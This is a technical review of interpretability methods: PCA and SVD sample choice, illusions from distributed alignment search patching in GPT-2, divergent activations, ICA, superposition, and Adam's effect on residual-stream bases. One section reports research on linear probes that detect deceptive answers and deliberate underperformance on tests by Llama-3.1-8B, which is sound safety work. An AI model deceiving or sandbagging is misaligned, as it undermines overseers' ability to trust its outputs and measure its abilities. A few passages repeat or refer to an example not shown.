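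A broad sample can work nearly as well as a specialised one if it includes examples of the tasks the model will face. *Swift-SVD* (2026) compared three kinds of sample data for compressing a model, then tested the model on seven sets of common-sense questions. A single mixture of data from all seven tests worked almost as well as separate data for each test, and both beat general web text. Because the mixture covered every test, the result doesn't show that variety helps with tasks missing from the sample.

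In some methods, the choice of sample text hardly matters. *RACE* (Tenison, Alabdulkareem et al., 2026) selects pairs of key and query coordinates by their size on sample text, and changing the text altered most test scores by less than 6%. The scores were measured after compression and a short round of fine-tuning, which may have hidden larger differences. *TriAttention* (2026), which also relies on statistics of keys and queries, reached 46.2% accuracy with the HTML code of Google's homepage as its sample and 46.7% with chat conversations. Ranking coordinates by size is cruder than finding principal components, so it is probably less able to fit the peculiarities of a sample. But *RACE* also compresses the values by projecting them onto their top singular vectors, much as PCA would, so the cruder ranking may not fully explain the results.

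### Choosing different directions from the same sample

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give the clearest evidence for weak features. They trained linear classifiers to detect deceptive answers from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used role-play examples for training and evaluated the classifiers on other situations, including a report about insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random deceptive answer as more deceptive than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

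| How they chose the directions | Insider-trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activation dimensions | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 19 components that a language model rated as general | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Components selected using labelled test-domain data | 0.93 | 0.83 |

All the components came from the role-play data. The best selections contained about 15 of the top 100, and the same number of highest-variance components did much worse. So the role-play data contained the useful directions, but ranking by variance didn't identify them. The selection in the last row used labels from the new situations, which an analyst wouldn't normally have. Yoo and Skapars also didn't ablate the components, so the language model may not use these directions.

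*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar result from using a language model's activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. Principal components fitted to one dataset always did worse on a second dataset than components fitted to the second. Directions chosen for how well they predicted brain activity also lost accuracy on new datasets, but they transferred better than principal components in every comparison.

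Directions chosen by their causal effect can also be informative on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used subspaces found with distributed alignment search (DAS) to predict whether a model's answer was correct. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two amounts, and an unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. They patched the subspace's activations from the new input into inputs that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the patched model gave the same answer as it had to the new input. If it did, the answer had probably come from the usual mechanism and was more likely to be right. Across five tasks, this raised the average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods. The method doesn't need the subspace to work on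 every new input, because a failure suggests that the model's answer is wrong.

Compression offers weaker support for choosing directions by their effect. On Llama 2-7B, *Complete-SVD* (2026) got better results by combining loss gradients with input statistics than by using either alone. But the gradients come from a sample too, so they can't show the importance of a direction that matters only on inputs outside that sample.

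Even directions that capture the new activations well may not explain the behaviour. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-2 transcoder on prompts designed to cause hallucinations. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. To measure faithfulness, they used the transcoder to rank features by importance, removed the top 32, and recorded how far the model's logit fell. A larger fall meant a higher score.

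The original transcoder scored 0.74. Rotating its features into the subspace with the most activation energy on the new prompts lowered the score to 0.44. Refitting the feature directions after the rotation raised it to 0.96, while refitting without the rotation gave 0.85. The rotation therefore helped only when the feature directions were also refitted. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapting a sparse autoencoder with the full method raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

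## When a subspace patch works through a pathway the model does not normally use

Choosing directions by their effect on the output can select a subspace that plays no part in the intact network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) has this risk because it keeps any subspace that, when patched, changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

### A network with three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden layer and the output are

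$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first neuron also equals $x$, but the output does not depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second neuron is always 0. It is an example of a dormant direction, which barely varies on normal inputs but would affect the output if changed.

Suppose we patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$. If the patch transfers the input, the output should rise from 1 to 5.

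| Patched part | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second neurons together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as patching the third neuron, even though the direction mixes two neurons that do nothing when patched separately. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). The patch therefore adds half of the first neuron's difference to the second neuron. The second neuron has an output weight of 2, so the output rises by 4, while the third neuron keeps its old value of 1.

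The last row is also odd because it shows that a larger patch can have a smaller effect. The plane of the first two neurons contains the direction that worked, but patching the whole plane gives each neuron the value it had on the other input, so the second neuron stays at 0.

More generally, take a disconnected direction $d$ and a dormant direction $u$ at right angles to it, and mix them at an angle α. Patching along $v = d\cos\alpha + u\sin\alpha$ moves the activation along $u$ by

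$$\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha\;\; d\cdot(h_A - h_B)$$

This is largest at 45°, where the two directions have equal weight.

Principal components are largely protected from this problem. If the activations have variance $\mathrm{var}(u)$ along a direction $u$, a component $v_j$ with variance $\lambda_j$ satisfies

$$(v_j \cdot u)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{var}(u)}{\lambda_j}$$

so a high-variance component can contain very little of a direction that hardly varies. In the toy network, the only component with any variance is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and patching it gives (5, 0, 5), which is exactly the activation for $x = 5$. DAS has no such protection. It trains on outputs alone, and the third neuron and the misleading direction produce the same outputs for every pair of inputs.

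### Name order in GPT-2

Such mixtures are likely in the hidden layer of an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, this layer has 3,072 neurons, and the matrix that follows, $W_{\text{out}}$, maps their activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The null space of $W_{\text{out}}$, the set of changes to the hidden layer that the matrix maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a mixture in the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the name that appeared only once. According to earlier research, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) add a signal to the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups but seems to contribute almost nothing.

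They trained one DAS direction in the hidden layer of this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched between sentences that differed only in name order, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary". A successful patch makes the model answer with the repeated name. The test sentences had different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences.

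They split the MLP direction into a part in the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$, which $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero, and a remainder, which we call the visible part. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one, as a percentage of its original value. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the repeated name tends to have the higher logit.

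| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, visible part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream direction, visible part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream direction, null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

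Higher numbers mean a stronger patch. A table caption in the conference version, published under the same title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), reverses this, but the main text defines the measure correctly.

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of that effect, even though patching that part alone does nothing. The toy network showed the same pattern. On normal inputs, the MLP's output along the direction that the later heads use varied little with name order, but after the patch it differed strongly between the two orders.

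The stream direction passed the same test, but with a substitute for the null space, because every direction in the stream can affect at least one later layer. Makelov and colleagues used the directions that do not affect the queries of the three main name-copying heads. These make up three quarters of the stream, the same proportion as in the MLP. They can still affect other modules, which may explain why the null-space part had some effect here.

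Two further results support the stream direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Of all the heads and MLP layers, only the four heads from the earlier research wrote different amounts along the stream direction depending on the name order.

### Why an unused MLP can produce an effect

To see whether the effect depended on anything the MLP had learned, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. They took the change that the patch caused in this random MLP and added it to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one.

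They attribute this to the MLP's position. Its hidden layer receives the name-order signal from the residual stream, so some direction in that layer varies with name order. $W_{\text{out}}$ can write along any direction of the stream, so another direction in the hidden layer could change the answer. They expect the same effect wherever an unused MLP lies between two modules that communicate through the stream, which is common.

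Using more dimensions doesn't solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional DAS subspace in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62% and flipped 13% of answers. Splitting each direction into its two parts and patching the resulting 200 dimensions lowered these figures to 17% and 2%. In the residual stream, the same split barely changed the results, which went from 190% and 89% to 200% and 86%.

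One could also describe the MLP as containing two subspaces that both carry name order and normally cancel. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a small example with the output

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

On normal inputs, the first two neurons are equal and cancel. Patching only the second neuron from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to −1, as if the patch had transferred the decision. Patching both neurons leaves the output at 1.

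Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, since any disconnected and dormant pair can be rewritten as a cancelling pair by taking the sum and difference of the two directions. But they think it is the less likely account of how the model works, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in every MLP of this kind. The random weights strengthen their case, because an untrained layer can't have learned to balance two signals.

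### Fact edits in layers that don't store the fact

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes what a model answers about a subject by adding a rank-one matrix to one MLP's output weights:

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a\,b^\top$$

The vector $b$ detects the subject in the hidden layer, and the edited layer then adds $a$ to the stream. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

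The toy network shows why this is possible. To make it output 5 when the input is 1, we can change the output weight of the first neuron from 0 to 4. The output is then 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 = 5. The first neuron had no influence before the edit. The edit works because this neuron varies with the input and is now connected to the output.

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a DAS direction in an MLP so that patching it made the model give the other fact's answer. The patches often succeeded, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the direction's null-space part. Patching the whole MLP had hardly any effect.

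Each of these patches corresponds to a rank-one edit. Patching from A into B along $v$ changes the layer's output by

$$\big(v\cdot(h_A - h_B)\big)\,W_{\text{out}}\,v$$

An edit adds the same vector as the patch if we set $a$ to that vector and choose $b$ so that $b \cdot h_B = 1$. Unlike the patch, the edit also acts on every other token, but the researchers found that this made a negligible difference to the predictions.

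They also did the reverse, approximating real ROME edits by interventions on a single direction. In layers 20 to 35 of the 48, the approximations closely matched the edits. When the researchers removed the null-space part of these directions, the probability of the new answer rose by less than a thousandth of the maximum possible increase. The edits therefore seem to rely mostly on information that the original layer received and ignored.

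The edits are supposed to change the model, so a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The objections of Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper they criticise.

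Their most technical objection is that the test fails the intended direction too. In the toy network, the output reads $h$ along (0, 2, 1), so the third neuron splits into a visible part and a null-space part:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0,\; 0.4,\; 0.2) + (0,\; -0.4,\; 0.8)$$

If we patch from 5 into 1 using only the visible part, the activation moves by 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the output rises to 1.8 instead of 5. By this standard, the third neuron would count as an illusion.

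However, the number 1.8 depends on whether the visible part is rescaled. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, but the visible part has a length of about 0.45.

| Direction | Output, full direction | Output, visible part as it is | Output, visible part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Rescaling removes the gap entirely in the toy network, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the problem worse. It also makes the test useless there, because both directions pass. The toy network has only one output, so every visible part lies along the same line and the rescaled test can't tell the directions apart. It can in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 visible dimensions. Without rescaling, the misleading direction in the toy network does better than the intended one. The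 toy network therefore shows that failing the test doesn't prove a direction is misleading.

They also argue that useful directions will naturally overlap the null space. Activations vary wherever earlier layers make them vary, and nothing in training keeps this variation out of directions that the next matrix maps to zero. Measurements in GPT-2 support this argument. A random direction in the MLP's hidden layer has on average 75% of its squared length in the null space, while the DAS direction had only about 42%. The overlap alone was therefore not suspicious. The evidence against the DAS direction is that its effect depended on the overlap and that patching the whole MLP had no such effect.

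Wu and colleagues regard these patterns as facts about how a network represents information. This view is fully defensible in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues show that if we rotate the coordinates so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes an axis, this axis carries the input to the output, and the other two axes are a disconnected direction and a dormant one. There is no mathematical reason to prefer the original neurons. In GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the outputs of attention heads. Makelov and colleagues object to this because the two kinds of module seem to do different jobs, which is a reasonable but unproven assumption.

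Wu and colleagues' most practical objection is that the effect is small. They judge DAS by how often a patch produces the predicted answer, which was around 85% of the time in their work on Alpaca. They read 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. When they repeated the experiment, they got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the two groups agree on the data and agree that the MLP carries little information about name order.

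They also distrust the logit measure because, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves while the behaviour stays the same. But in the GPT-2 experiment, the right name started out about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference cuts that ratio to about 6. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads write the signal, so one module would rarely flip an answer alone.

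The fact experiment had much higher success rates, but Wu and colleagues point out that it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Neither experiment shows a DAS subspace that works through a dormant pathway and reliably controls answers on new inputs. In the name task, the direction generalised but rarely flipped an answer, and in the fact task, the researchers didn't test generalisation. The toy network proves that a patch through a dormant pathway can fully control the output, and the random MLP shows that DAS can find an effect where the model has learned nothing. It is still unclear how often this would mislead someone who insists on high accuracy with new inputs.

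### Activations the network would never produce

In the toy network, every normal activation has the form $(x, 0, x)$, so the misleading patch creates an activation, $(3, 2, 1)$, that no input could produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such activations divergent and examines when they matter.

Divergence from natural activations is too common to be a reason for rejecting an experiment. Suppose a layer's activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the circle. The study proves that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the neuron axes avoid this. It also measured divergence for three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a difference between average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's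 reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

Some divergence is harmless. The correct patch in the toy network also gives an impossible activation, (1, 0, 5), but it differs from the natural (5, 0, 5) only in the first neuron, which the output ignores. Divergence can also be harmless if the patch changes only the size of a value and the later layers respond only to its sign.

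The misleading patch differs from (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), and this difference doesn't change the output either, since 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. The divergence is harmless if we claim only that the patch makes the network output 5, but it is harmful if we claim that the network normally uses the patched direction.

The study's main example of harm has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive (a ReLU). A positive sum means class A:

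$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the class B activations should turn them into class A activations.

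| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the decision for both activations. For the first, it switches on $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input, while for the second it uses a unit that class A also uses. Using principal components to avoid dormant directions wouldn't help, because the steering direction varies on natural inputs and only the combination of values is unnatural.

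As a safeguard, the study suggests moving the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, although such a mixture isn't always natural itself. The correction switches off $u_3$ and removes the effect. But it moves both steered activations to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is zero, so it also removes the effect that worked through a normal unit.

A patch can also look safe in one context and cause trouble in another. The study extends the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After steering, the network switches to class C once the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas natural activations never lead to class C when the value is below 1. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

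### Training patches to stay realistic

As a partial remedy, the study adds a term to the DAS training loss. For every patch, it averages natural activations that already have the variable values the patch is supposed to create. With $\hat{h}$ for the patched activation and $h^*$ for this average, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h^*)\right)$$

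where ε sets how much realism counts. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the patches.

A variant compares only the subspaces assigned to the hypothesis's variables and doesn't train on outputs. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. It was also more accurate than ordinary DAS on classes left out of training. Divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes, though only in a small artificial setting.

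Realistic patches still don't identify the neurons that matter. In the toy network, the first version of the loss would favour (1, 0, 1)/√2, because patching it gives exactly (5, 0, 5). Half of that direction's squared length lies along the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. According to the study, less divergence also lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

### Checks for a subspace patch

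A study that uses a successful patch to explain how a network works should run several further checks:

1. **Test on new inputs.** Train the subspace on many varied examples and test it on different ones. Report how many answers flip as well as the change in logit difference.
2. **Patch the whole module.** If this does much less than patching the subspace, the subspace may work through a dormant pathway or by upsetting a balance between signals.
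3. **Remove the null-space part.** Rescale what remains to length one before patching it. A large drop in the effect is a warning, and more convincing if the whole module also has little effect.
4. **Randomise the module.** If DAS finds an equally strong subspace with random weights, the original result reveals little about what the module learned.
5. **Search at neighbouring points.** Wu and colleagues flipped about 11% of answers in the stream before layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 69% after the layer. This suggests that the layer's attention heads supply much of the signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since later layers receive everything through it.
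6. **Trace the direction on normal inputs.** Some earlier module should write different amounts along it when the property changes, and some later module should read it.
7. **Isolate the unnatural part of the patch.** Run PCA on the natural activations closest to the patched one, and subtract what the top components capture. Then add the remainder to other natural activations. If the output changes, the divergence may be causing the result.

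The last check should cover as many contexts as possible, though no experiment can cover them all.

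## Why principal components do not line up with neurons

The three-neuron network that copies its input is linear, so we can rotate its coordinates and get an equally good description of what it does. The hidden layers of most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a special role. PCA uses only the mean and covariance of the activations, so it ignores this role, and its components coincide with neurons only under particular conditions.

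### When a component is a single neuron

If the neurons are uncorrelated and all have different variances, each principal component is exactly one neuron. Correlation rotates the components away from the neurons. For two neurons with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, where $a > b$, the angle θ between the first component and the first neuron satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{a-b}$$

As $b$ approaches $a$, the angle approaches 45° even if the correlation is tiny. Two neurons with a variance of 5 each and a covariance of 0.01 have the components (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which mix them equally.

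A large difference in variance has the opposite effect, which is why multiplying one neuron by ten in the four-input example left the first component only 3.5° from that neuron.

### Rotation and nonlinearity

Weight matrices can absorb a rotation of the activations without changing the output, as in SliceGPT, but a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately can't.

ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). Along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the original vector (2, −1) has values 0.71 and 2.12. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and rotating back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). Reordering the neurons doesn't change what the layer computes, but almost any other rotation does.

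Removing a component can also produce values that a neuron could never output. If we remove the first component from (6, 4) without restoring the mean, we subtract (5, 5) and get (1, −1), but a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative value. The next layer learned its weights from inputs where the second neuron was zero or positive. A positive weight on that neuron could only raise the input to a neuron in the next layer, but now it lowers it. GPT-2's MLP neurons have almost the same restriction because they use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that never goes below about −0.17.

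Restoring the mean solves the problem for the four original inputs, but not for every input. For the activation (0, 8), mean ablation of the first component subtracts (1, 1), which gives (−1, 7). Raising the −1 to 0 would put back half of what the ablation removed along the component.

Training can also make activations gather around the directions along which the nonlinearity acts. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested this in small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. In one, the compressed layer had 24 neurons, and Bird applied the nonlinear function tanh along 48 other directions instead of along the neurons. Bird then swept a cone with a half-angle of about 26° through the planes between these directions and counted the activations inside it at each angle.

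After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neurons. The untrained network showed no such clusters. No nonlinear function came immediately before the measured layer, so the limits of tanh can't have forced the activations into this arrangement. Bird used small image models and removed other possible causes of alignment, so the effect may be weaker or messier in large networks.

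### Equal variances

Even when each neuron has a clear role of its own, PCA may be unable to find the neurons. Suppose two neurons each switch between 2 and 4, independently of each other. The four possible activations are (4, 4), (4, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 2), and if all are equally common, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance along any unit vector $(v_1, v_2)$ is $v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$, so every pair of orthogonal directions is a valid set of principal components. The software returns one pair, and trivial changes to the sample determine which. For example, the first component is (0.71, 0.71) if the analyst records (4, 4) twice, but (0.71, −0.71) if the analyst records (4, 2) twice instead.

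The data do contain enough information to identify the neurons, but not in their covariance. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. A common version first rescales the principal components to equal variance, then chooses the rotation in which the scores look least like a bell curve. One measure of this is kurtosis. For values $z$ with mean $\bar{z}$, it is

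$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z - \bar{z})^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(z-\bar{z})^2]\right)^2}$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In the example, each neuron's values have a kurtosis of 1, and the scores along either diagonal have a kurtosis of 2. The neurons' kurtosis is further from 3, so ICA selects the neurons.

### Orthogonal components and overlapping features

PCA also forces its components to be at right angles, although the properties that a network represents often correlate or partly overlap, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. Take a feature along $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and another along $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with independent strengths that each have variance 1. The covariance matrix is

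$$C = d_1 d_1^\top + d_2 d_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Consider two features that point along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and have independent strengths, each with variance 1. The principal components are (0.89, 0.45), with variance 1.6, and (0.45, −0.89), with variance 0.4. The first lies halfway between the two features, so ablating it removes 80% of the squared length of both and can't remove one while keeping the other. Independent component analysis (ICA) can separate the features if their strengths don't follow a bell curve. It rescales the data so that independent features lie at right angles, finds their directions, and then reverses the rescaling, so the final directions don't have to be orthogonal.

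Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, compared the methods on a set of filters whose properties they knew in advance. They built 28 Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes in an image, and varied the filters in three ways: frequency (how narrow the preferred stripes are), angle, and phase (which side of an edge is dark). They then proceeded as follows:

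1. They recorded the filters' activations on photographs.
2. They reduced the activations to three or six dimensions with each method.
3. They took 32 evenly spaced points along each dimension and, for each point, optimised an image until it produced roughly the corresponding activation.
4. They looked at each series of images and judged which property was changing.

With either number of dimensions, PCA recovered frequency and phase but not angle, while ICA recovered all three. Two other methods recovered none of them. One was non-negative matrix factorisation, which might seem better suited to ReLU neurons because it avoids negative scores.

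Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed angle because its components must be orthogonal. The comparison with ICA doesn't isolate this cause, because ICA also uses information beyond the covariance, which would help if several directions had similar variances. The judgements were also visual and subjective, and the researchers warn of confirmation bias.

They repeated the comparison on the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, using seven properties that an earlier study of individual neurons had suggested. With 16 components, PCA found five of the seven in the first layer and six in the second, and ICA found all seven in both. PCA doesn't always miss the same property. This time it found angle in both layers but missed frequency in the first.

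### More features than dimensions

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) defines superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that aren't orthogonal. A layer with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ principal components, so under superposition at least some features can't have a component of their own.

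Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\; 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\; -0.87)$$

If exactly one feature is active at a time, always with strength 1, and all are active equally often, the mean is zero and the variance is ½ in every direction. PCA therefore gives an arbitrary pair of components.

A later layer can recover the features by taking the dot product of the activation with each feature's direction and applying ReLU. When only feature 2 is active, the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The table shows how ablating the direction of feature 1 changes this readout.

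| Active features | Activation | Readout | After ablating $d_1$ | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 0.87) | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | (0, −0.87) | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The ablation removes feature 1 as intended, but it also weakens the other two by a quarter and makes them exact opposites, so they cancel completely if they are active together. Even an experimenter who knows a feature's true direction can't remove that feature here without affecting the others.

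The last row also shows that superposition works badly when features occur together, since the readout was only half as strong even before the ablation. Huang and Hahn argue that networks should therefore superpose mutually exclusive features, such as the possible identities of the previous word, and keep features that often occur together closer to orthogonal.

They tested this in a network that had to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features formed two groups of 20. At most one feature in each group was active at a time, and 25% of the time none was. After training, features from different groups were orthogonal, while those in the same group overlapped within a five-dimensional subspace. The reconstruction missed only 5.9% of the variance.

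The natural parts of this layer are thus two subspaces, not 12 neurons or 40 separate directions. PCA would probably have trouble finding them because the groups have the same statistics, so their directions differ little in variance. Huang and Hahn instead recovered the groups almost perfectly by looking for a rotation that puts each activation close to some other activation within each subspace. If a subspace contains only one group, its activations lie along a few lines and have near neighbours, whereas mixing the groups spreads them out.

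### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

A principal component of a transformer's residual stream can lie close to a single coordinate axis. This is surprising because the stream should not have a privileged basis, a set of coordinates with special significance. Modules read from the stream and write to it through full matrices, which could be adjusted to cancel a rotation of the stream, so a strong feature should be spread over many coordinates.

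Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied why this expectation fails. In a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates whose values sometimes exceeded 6, far above the normal range. To avoid relying on such a threshold, they also calculated the kurtosis of the entries within each activation vector. Random directions should give a kurtosis of about 3, and a vector with all its length on one of 1,280 coordinates has a kurtosis of almost 1,280. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

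One possible cause of the outliers was LayerNorm, the rescaling step before each module, because it treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. They replaced it with a version that works identically after any rotation, and the outliers remained.

Another suspect was rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. They rotated all the matrices in the trained model, which changed the loss by only a tiny amount. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the modules:

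| Training setup | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates where modules compute |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | far above 3 | same coordinates as the stream |
| One rotation shared by all modules | almost exactly 3 | far above 3 |
| A different rotation for every read and write | almost exactly 3 | slightly above 3 |

All three models performed about equally well, so transformers don't need outlier coordinates to align with the stream. The alignment arises inside the modules and is strong only if those modules use the same coordinates.

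### The role of the Adam optimiser

By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the optimiser that most language models use in training. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient $g$. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m_i$, and squared gradient, $s_i$, and updates each weight separately:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{s_i} + \epsilon}$$

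Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. If we leave out ε and correct the averages for their starting values, Adam's first step divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value. For the gradient (3, 4), gradient descent moves the weights against (3, 4), while Adam moves them against (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves against (1, 0), which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Unlike gradient descent's path, Adam's therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

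*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured this in a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam found by about a third of its size but did not change the result of gradient descent. Swapping coordinates or flipping their signs had no effect on either method. Over twelve problems, the rotation changed Adam's solutions but did not make them systematically better or worse.

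Caples and Neuhaus give the most direct evidence from a language model in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. The kurtosis of the residual stream's entries rose to more than 100 above that of a normal distribution with Adam, but stayed close to the normal value throughout training with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

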